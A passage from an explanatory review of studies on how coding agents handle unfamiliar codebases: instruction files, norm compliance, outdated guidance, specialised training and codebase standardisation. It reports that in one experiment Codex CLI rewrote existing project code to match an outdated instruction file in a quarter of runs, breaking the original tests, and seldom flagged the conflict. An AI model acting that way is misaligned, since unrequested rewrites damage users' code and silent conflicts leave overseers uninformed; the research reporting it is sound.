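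The increase in cost was much clearer. Model-written files made tasks 20 per cent more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23 per cent on the new tasks. Developer-written files added about 19 per cent on average across the four agents.

Most of this extra cost seems to come from additional work rather than from reading the file, because costs weren't higher with longer files. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more code. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice on testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21 per cent on the new tasks and 16 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, and its success rates didn't change significantly.

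Agents did follow many of the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that difference must come from the projects, since developers mostly mention `uv` in projects that use it. But agents also used more of each repository's own tools with a file than without one.

Overviews of the codebase were less useful. Agents did not find the files they needed to change any faster with an overview. GPT-5.1 mini was slower with one because it ran several commands to find the instruction file and then reread it, although the file was already in its context.

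Instruction files have only a small effect on success partly because they often repeat information available elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the other documentation and example code from the repositories. Model-written files then improved results by an average of 2.7 per cent across the three agents tested, and did better than developer-written files. A company with an undocumented codebase may therefore benefit more from instruction files than the small overall effect suggests.

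The researchers also designed the tests to accept any correct implementation. They gave agents detailed task descriptions and edited the tests for 25 tasks to remove unnecessary requirements. This makes the benchmark fairer, but an agent gains nothing by following a local naming or error-handling convention unless a test happens to depend on it. All the projects were also in Python, whose common tools models know well.

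### Fewer slow test runs

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that suggests written guidance has a benefit the success rate doesn't measure. The experiment tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Agents had no guidance, the full instruction file in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could open when needed.

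Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 per cent of its attempts without guidance and 55.6 per cent with either the full file or the wiki. Codex succeeded in 58.8 per cent without guidance, 56.9 per cent with the full file and 52.9 per cent with the wiki. These differences are weak evidence of any effect, because Claude Code was tested on only 15 tasks and Codex on 17. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point improvement 43 per cent of the time.

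The instruction file for one of the repositories, a compiler called opshin, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times when the same text was in a wiki page. Average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The sample was tiny and Codex showed no such saving, so this is only an indication, but the effect is plausible because an agent without the warning could learn how long the suite takes only by waiting.

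Khatri also examined four tasks in which the agent failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug that knowing general facts about the repository would not have fixed.

### Scoring function and practice separately

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance with RepoNormBench, which has 121 feature requests from six fairly small Python repositories. Tests check whether each feature works, and separate programs check up to 160 project norms.

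For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text, and its code passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires. The task description didn't mention the changelog.

He et al. compared three conditions. In the baseline, agents had only the task and the repository, including its existing documentation. In the second, they also had general documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki. In the third, they had a set of rules from the researchers' own tool, RepoNorm.

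For each rule, RepoNorm records the required behaviour, the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions. It collects some rules from documentation and configuration files and infers others from code. In Jinja, several functions return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. The first version of RepoNorm's rule covered every function that turns a list into a single value, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns empty text, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to functions that select one item, such as `first` and `max`.

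The compliance score for each task is the share of its norms that the agent followed, leaving out any that a checker couldn't decide:

compliance = norms followed / (norms followed + norms broken)

The benchmark averages this over all tasks. In the table, "contribution norms" are norms about tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code, style and type annotations.

| Model and measure | Baseline (%) | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
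|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, feature works | 59.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, contribution norms | 33.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, feature works and all norms followed | 3.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, feature works | 44.6 | 44.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, contribution norms | 32.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, feature works and all norms followed | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
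| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, feature works | 30.6 | 37.2 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, contribution norms | 25.3 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, feature works and all norms followed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 points, and the confidence intervals exclude zero for every model. Working features improved by 6 to 9 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. CodeWiki helped two models produce more working features but had little effect on their compliance, possibly because explaining how a codebase works doesn't necessarily tell an agent what its maintainers expect from a contribution.

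Across all types of norm, RepoNorm reduced the share of broken norms by 13 to 21 per cent. SWE-CC found a similar reduction of about a fifth when agents had the rules in a local file.

Incomplete guidance may explain part of this, since RepoNorm's rules fully covered only 22 per cent of the benchmark's norms and partly covered another 18 per cent. In a sample of its rules, about 86 per cent were accurate. Agents using RepoNorm used 34 per cent more tokens and took 25 per cent more time than in the baseline. Preparing the rules took only about nine minutes per repository version.

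He and colleagues tested only small models. Larger models might follow more norms without help, or make better use of the same rules. They also designed both the tool and the benchmark, though they didn't consult the tool's output when they wrote the norms.

### Compliance in real commits

Controlled tasks may not resemble everyday use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public repositories, comparing each with the instruction file in force at the time.

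They could check only a small fraction of the instructions:

| Requirement | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Appears in an instruction file | 14,902 |
| Is explicit | 10,324 |
| Also describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leaves evidence in the repository | 6,552 |
| Also has a generated check that passed validation | 4,123 |
| Also applies to at least one commit | 2,053 |

"Run the linter before committing" is a clear and concrete instruction, but a commit doesn't show whether the agent followed it. The study would exclude Tidewell's instruction to use `./check` for the same reason. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8 per cent of the explicit, concrete instructions, but only 2.9 per cent of those that could be checked from commits. The study therefore provides the least evidence about commands and build tools, which are often what makes an environment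 unusual.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4 per cent of instructions every time and never followed 37.3 per cent. Many instructions applied to only one commit, so no intermediate result was possible. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86 per cent were followed either every time or never.

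Compliance averaged 63.6 per cent for implementation instructions and 49.2 per cent for testing instructions. Copilot averaged 66.0 per cent, compared with 52.2 for Claude Code and 51.2 for Codex. The agents worked in different repositories with different instructions, so the averages aren't a fair ranking.

Faulty checks could have produced some of the split. A language model wrote the checks. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that 71.3 per cent implemented the instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A check with this error could fail every commit, even if the agent always followed the instruction. Other checks could pass a commit because they found nothing relevant in it.

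The study also doesn't compare agents' work with and without the instructions. If a file requires a common naming style, an agent may use that style because of the file or because it would have done so anyway. The 59.8 per cent figure shows how often agents' work matched the instructions, but not how much the instructions changed that work.

### When the file is out of date

An instruction that agents follow reliably can do harm once it is wrong. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8 per cent of AI configuration files after committing them. Some of those files may still have been accurate, but in another study, of 356 public repositories, 23 per cent had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

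Xu and Wu tested agents on 40 small Python projects they had made, in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages where every module used Python's `logging` library. They tested 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so a model's general preference couldn't explain the result.

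Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project in four separate runs, for 320 runs in total. Two of the four runs used only the outdated file, and the other two also had one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file. That sentence required the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

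| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that matched the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Code runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

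Without the sentence, 90.1 per cent of all choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code nearly always reported the conflict, so it hadn't overlooked the code. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, a quarter of its total, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. But for conventions about money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

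Xu and Wu attribute this to models ranking instructions above tool output. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how the outdated rule reached the model. A direct test would put the same rule in an ordinary document that the agent opens itself, so that both the rule and the code arrive as tool output.

The added sentence works only if the code is right. In *Precedent or Intent?*, maintainers had decided to replace an existing pattern, and agents succeeded by following the written rule instead of the code. Suppose Tidewell's developers decide that new code should raise exceptions, but haven't yet converted the old functions that return result objects. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence might copy the old functions. A more precise rule would be: "New code raises exceptions. Existing functions still return result objects until we convert them." The experiment included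 no unfinished migrations, so it's unclear which instruction an agent would follow if it had both. Either way, it would be useful for the agent to report the conflict.

### Why better conduct may not raise test scores

These results are compatible. An instruction file can raise a resolve rate only on tasks that an agent would otherwise fail because it lacks a local fact or follows the wrong default. The expected gain is roughly:

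gain = share of tasks that fail for this reason × share of those that the file fixes

If 6 per cent of tasks fail for lack of a local fact and the guidance file fixes half of them, the resolve rate rises by 3 percentage points. Khatri estimates that a study needs about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a 3-point effect would take roughly 1,300 to 2,200. The experiments so far could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. If the extra instructions also distract the agent on other tasks, the net gain will be smaller.

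Agents can also follow project rules much more often without any change in the resolve rate, since most tests don't check those rules. The value of an instruction depends on what an agent would do without it:

| Possible line in Tidewell's file | Likely benefit |
|---|---|
| "Run tests with `./check`, never `pytest`" | Prevents misleading failures and changes to the wrong setting |
| "Return a result object from any function that can fail" | Saves a reviewer from rejecting working code, but may not affect a test |
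| "Install packages from the internal mirror" | Saves a failed installation and a search for the address |
| A list of folders and what they contain | Probably little, since an agent can list the folders itself |

Gloaguen and colleagues likewise recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the README doesn't cover, such as unusual conventions. Shorter files are also easier to keep up to date. If Tidewell's file named port 5544, somebody would have to edit it whenever the port changed. The line about `./check` would stay correct, because the script starts the database on whichever port the project currently uses.

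## Should the model be adapted to the codebase, or the codebase to the model?

An instruction file has to override a model's defaults in every session. A company can instead try to change those defaults by training a model on its own code, or change the codebase so that they are correct. Researchers have tested training in controlled comparisons, but the evidence for changing the codebase comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own projects.

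### Training examples without tests

To train an agent on a repository, developers need recordings of an agent working in it. The usual method is to break the code until a test fails and keep the sessions in which an agent repairs it. This requires a working test suite, which can be hard to set up in an unusual environment.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, avoid the need for tests by having a larger model, the teacher, do each job twice:

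1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, drawn from a list of 51 types of bug. It explores the repository and makes a change.
2. It describes the change in the form of a pull request.
3. In a new session, it sees only the description and tries to make the same change again.
4. A program compares the two changes line by line.

The comparison produces a score:

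r = lines of the first change that reappear in the second / all lines of the first change

If the first change has 20 lines and the second reproduces 12 of them, r is 0.6. When training on a single repository, Shen and colleagues kept second sessions with an r of at least 0.5, along with some of the first sessions.

The strictness of this check made little difference. In a wider experiment with up to 7,400 examples, models trained on sessions that reproduced none of the original change performed about as well as those trained on perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong solution can show useful skills, such as finding the right file. They think correct code may matter more once a model has those skills.

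The method compares the teacher's changes only with each other, which is a weakness on private code that the experiments didn't test. If the teacher raises a `ValueError` in both of its Tidewell sessions, the two changes match and the student learns the wrong convention.

### A specialised model against larger ones

The student was Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Shen and colleagues trained a separate copy on 8,000 sessions from each of three repositories, and put the cost at about $1,300 per repository. They chose those sessions from at least 46,000 per repository, so a company that wanted as many to choose from might pay more.

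They then tested each copy on the SWE-bench Verified tasks from its own repository. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with a context limit of about 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher, has 110 billion parameters, and Devstral Small 2 is a general coding model with 24 billion.

| Repository and context | Specialised Qwen 3-32B | GLM-4.5-Air | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
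| Django, 32K | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| SymPy, 32K | 51.1 | 48.9 | 47.6 |
| Sphinx, 32K | 37.1 | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Django, 64K | 56.6 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| SymPy, 64K | 48.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Sphinx, 64K | 35.6 | 48.9 | 53.8 |

With the smaller context, the specialised models slightly outscored their much larger teacher on Django and SymPy, but these leads are within the normal variation between runs. They also depend on how the researchers filtered the training sessions, because the table reports the filter that scored best on each repository's test tasks. Without filtering, all three specialised models scored below the teacher.

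With the larger context, both general models won on every repository. Shen and colleagues attribute this to having trained their models only on sessions of up to 32,000 tokens.

The better evidence for specialisation comes from comparing specialised training data with data from many repositories. A copy of Qwen trained on 10,000 sessions from many repositories solved 45.6 per cent of the Django tasks, almost 7 points below the Django specialist. On SymPy, the specialist's advantage was only 2 points. Doubling the context raised Devstral's Django score by 11 points without any training on Django sessions.

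Shen and colleagues used the public codebases Django, SymPy and Sphinx as stand-ins for private code, and had no test tasks from a private codebase. All three were probably in Qwen's original training data. The gain on private code could be larger, because the student model would start with less knowledge of the code, or smaller, because the teacher model would also have less.

### Training on Google's internal code

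*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal data. The data include private code and documentation, as well as records of engineers' work, such as a reviewer's comment paired with the edit that resolved it, or the edits that turned a failing build into a passing one. Such records may reveal conventions that finished code doesn't show.

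In September 2025, Google randomly gave 29,000 developers either this model or ordinary Gemini for seven working days, without telling them which. Most of the use was of an agent in the code editor. With the specialised model:

- developers needed 23 per cent fewer iterations
- they accepted 4.5 per cent more of the suggested blocks of code
- accepted code was 17 per cent more likely to survive into the final submission
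- submitted changes that used the agent rose by 11 to 14 per cent

This is strong evidence that the training helped, because the developers were doing their ordinary work on private code. The ordinary model also needed more turns to get internal build rules and imports right, where an unfamiliar environment should cause trouble. But the percentages are relative, and Kini and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates, so a 17 per cent improvement in survival could mean a rise from 40 to 47 per cent or from 80 to 93. Some developers also noticed a drop in quality and looked for ways to get the specialised model back, so the test wasn't perfectly blind.

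It is less clear what the model learned. In separate benchmark tests, it scored 5 per cent higher than ordinary Gemini on both Google's internal engineering tasks and the public tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the training may have improved its coding in general as well as its knowledge of Google's code. Kini and colleagues also found that benchmarks often failed to capture what developers valued, so the internal score may understate the benefit.

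The study compared the specialised model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 3 existed by the time of publication. It didn't include a comparison with a general model that could search internal documentation. A newer model or better search might therefore have produced some of the same gain at a lower cost.

Training on internal code can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had. Google's first attempt continued training from the finished Gemini base model, and its scores on general tasks collapsed:

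| Version | Data science (%) | Code from descriptions (%) | Competitive programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| First attempt | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Revised method | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The revised method mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the internal data and started from a copy of the model saved before pretraining had finished. It recovered most of the loss. Kini and colleagues present their approach as one other organisations can follow, but few companies have access to a model's original training data and unfinished copies.

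### More variety in training

A specialised model can also become dependent on one harness. Shen and colleagues recorded all their training sessions in SWE-agent, and their model did much worse with other tool formats, even when the differences were small. In Claude Code, it tried to call a `submit` tool that existed only in SWE-agent. The team had to write a program to translate between the two harnesses.

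Model developers can reduce this problem by training on more varied environments, as the Qwen Team did in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team increased the number of programming languages in its GitHub data from 92 to 370, created about 800,000 tasks with tests, and recorded sessions in six harnesses. It also varied the tool-call format, including JSON, XML and Python-style calls.

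Training in one harness transferred poorly to others. Training in OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, although training in SWE-agent helped somewhat in OpenHands. But training on more tool formats, with the same amount of data, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

The team also tested whether models could call tools correctly in the formats of five coding programs. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7 per cent and never scored below 83. GPT-5.2 ranged from 14 to 84 per cent, while GLM-4.7 scored 100 per cent in one format and zero in another.

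This wasn't a clear test of unseen formats, because the team doesn't state whether it excluded the five formats from training, and it used its in-house benchmarks to guide the model's development. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.7 per cent, slightly more than the model the team optimised for this skill.

The results on complete tasks are mixed. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which had trained on sessions from three harnesses, solved between 70.6 and 71.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 68.4 and 76.0 per cent in the same three. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score varied from 25.8 to 36.2 per cent depending on the harness and tool format.

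OpenAI, like Cursor, trains its coding models in its own harness, according to an employee quoted by software developer Willison (2026). That should help customers who use OpenAI's harness, but a company that builds its own harness may benefit more from a model trained on several harnesses.

A model that handles any tool format can still mistake `gatepost` for OAuth. The Qwen team's tests covered harnesses and provide no evidence about private libraries or local conventions.

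### Building with common technologies

An OpenAI team instead designed a codebase around its agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that the team started from an empty repository in August 2025, with Codex writing all of the code. After five months, the repository had about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven.

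The team favoured technologies often described as "boring". Lopopolo gives three reasons why these tend to be easier for agents: their parts combine well, their interfaces are stable, and they are well represented in training data. Only the last reason concerns familiarity, so a simple tool with a stable interface might be easy for an agent even if the model had never seen it.

The team sometimes chose custom code over the popular option. To limit how many operations ran at once, for example, Codex wrote a small helper instead of using a public package. The team could connect the helper to its own monitoring tools and test it completely, and agents could read and change its code.

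The codebase also has its own strict rules. Each business area consists of fixed layers, and custom checks reject code that depends on the wrong layer. A model couldn't know these rules from training, but an agent that breaks one gets an error message explaining how to fix it. The team seems to have benefited as much from making its rules checkable as from using common tools.

This is a company's account of its own product, without a comparison project. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds no explanation of how the team verified that the software did what it should. Lopopolo cautions that other projects shouldn't expect the same autonomy without a similar investment.

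### Keeping an uncommon codebase

Stripe, a payments company, kept its unusual codebase and built a harness for it. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that work without supervision on a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. Most of the server code is Ruby without Rails, the framework most Ruby developers would expect. The code also uses many in-house libraries that Stripe calls "natively unfamiliar to LLMs".

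A minion typically starts from a chat message and finishes with a pull request for a person to review. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains how the harness handles local practice:

- **Fixed steps.** Ordinary code runs the style checks and pushes the changes, so the agent can't forget them.
- **Local rules.** Most instructions apply to particular folders or file types, and the harness loads them only when the agent reaches those files.
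- **Prepared machines.** Each agent gets a standard development machine, ready in ten seconds, with Stripe's code and services already loaded.
- **Limited retries.** If the tests fail, the agent gets one more attempt before a person takes over.

Stripe built these machines for its engineers before it had the agents. They remove much of the set-up work that agents failed at in the experiments described earlier.

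Stripe reports that it merges over 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by minions, its coding agents. This shows that agents can do useful work in an uncommon codebase, but not how often they fail. Stripe doesn't publish how many runs are abandoned or compare the results with those from more conventional code. Its examples include small jobs such as fixing unreliable tests, and any agent would look good if its tasks were easy.

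Developers also still do much of the work alongside agents. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports more than 57,000 pull requests created with AI assistance in March 2026. At 1,000 to 1,300 a week, minions would have produced the equivalent of only 8 to 10 per cent of that.

### The cost of keeping a model up to date

Retraining a small model is fairly cheap. A company that repeated SERA's $1,300 process every month would spend $15,600 a year, plus the cost of running the model on at least one large GPU. It would also need test tasks from its own repository to tell whether each new version was better.

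The greater drawback is probably using a weaker model. In the Qwen team's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78 to 79 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The Django specialist solved at most 57 per cent of the Django tasks, which make up nearly half of the benchmark. The two tests used different settings, but a gap of about 20 points is much larger than any gain Shen and colleagues measured from specialisation. They argue that small specialised models can beat frontier systems on a company's own code, but they didn't test any frontier systems on the three repositories.

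Training examples may also become less useful when the base model changes. Shen and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 scored 32.6 per cent after training on examples from an earlier method, SWE-smith, while the newer Qwen 3 scored only 25.3 per cent, although it was trained on fewer examples.

A codebase's conventions can also change. If Tidewell's developers decide to replace result objects with exceptions, they can correct an instruction file in a minute. A model trained on the old code will still use result objects by default until they retrain it or override that default with instructions. Specialisation therefore works best for conventions that rarely change.

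Training a model on the codebase makes most sense for two kinds of organisation. One is a hospital, bank or defence contractor that can't send its code to an outside company. It has to choose among models it can run itself, so the gap to frontier models matters less, but it should still compare a specialised model with a larger general one. The other is a company like Google, which develops its own models and can spread the cost of training over tens of thousands of developers. For a company that can use frontier models and has a few dozen engineers, the evidence for training is weak.

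### The cost of a more standard codebase

Some local differences are accidents of history, and others exist for good reason. Tidewell has both:

| Local practice | More standard version | What Tidewell would lose |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` fails because packages come from an internal mirror | Set the mirror's address in pip's configuration | Nothing |
| `./check` starts the database before the tests | Configure pytest to start the database itself | Almost nothing |
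| Settings are in `tidewell.tbl` | Convert them to TOML, a common format | Some time, and any feature that TOML lacks |
| Functions return result objects | Raise exceptions | A visible sign that a function can fail |
| `gatepost` issues single-use tickets | Use OAuth with reusable tokens | The protection that a stolen ticket can't work twice |

The first two changes make the agent's usual command work and would help new employees as much as agents. The last would weaken the service's security to suit a tool that may read documentation better next year. A clear description of `gatepost` and a specific error message would have fewer drawbacks.

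The balance also depends on the age and size of the codebase. A startup that hasn't chosen its tools yet gives up little by picking common ones, and OpenAI's team was in the same position. To switch to common tools, Stripe would have to replace code that handles over a trillion dollars of payments a year, and every mistake could be expensive. A long migration would also leave old code in place for agents to copy.

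Böckeler doubts that adding strict checks and a custom harness to older codebases would be worth the effort. She suggests that many are so inconsistent that a team might be overwhelmed by alerts. Stripe is a partial counterexample, but it had already been building tools and tests for its human engineers for years. Standardising is hardest for a company with an old codebase and no such foundation, though such a company also has the strongest reason to do it.

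### Will popular tools become more entrenched?

If many companies standardise to suit agents, they may strengthen the feedback loop that the Matthew-effect study warned about. Böckeler also thinks AI may push developers towards fewer combinations of tools, because they will prefer those with good harnesses and care less about small annoyances in code they no longer write by hand.

Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, thinks the pull towards well-known tools may be weakening. He gets excellent results with brand-new command-line tools when he first tells the agent to read their help text. This is one developer's experience with his own tools, and his prompt names the exact commands, which gives the agent a much stronger cue than the SharePoint agent had. But it suggests that good built-in documentation can offset some of a new tool's disadvantage.

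Agents may also make teams less reliant on some popular packages. OpenAI's helper shows that a team can now have an agent write a small replacement with little effort, although somebody then has to maintain it.

An ordinary company has little reason to choose a rarer tool just to prevent entrenchment, because its private code won't normally influence what future models learn. The risk matters more to the makers of new languages and frameworks, and to the model developers who decide how much of each language to include in training.
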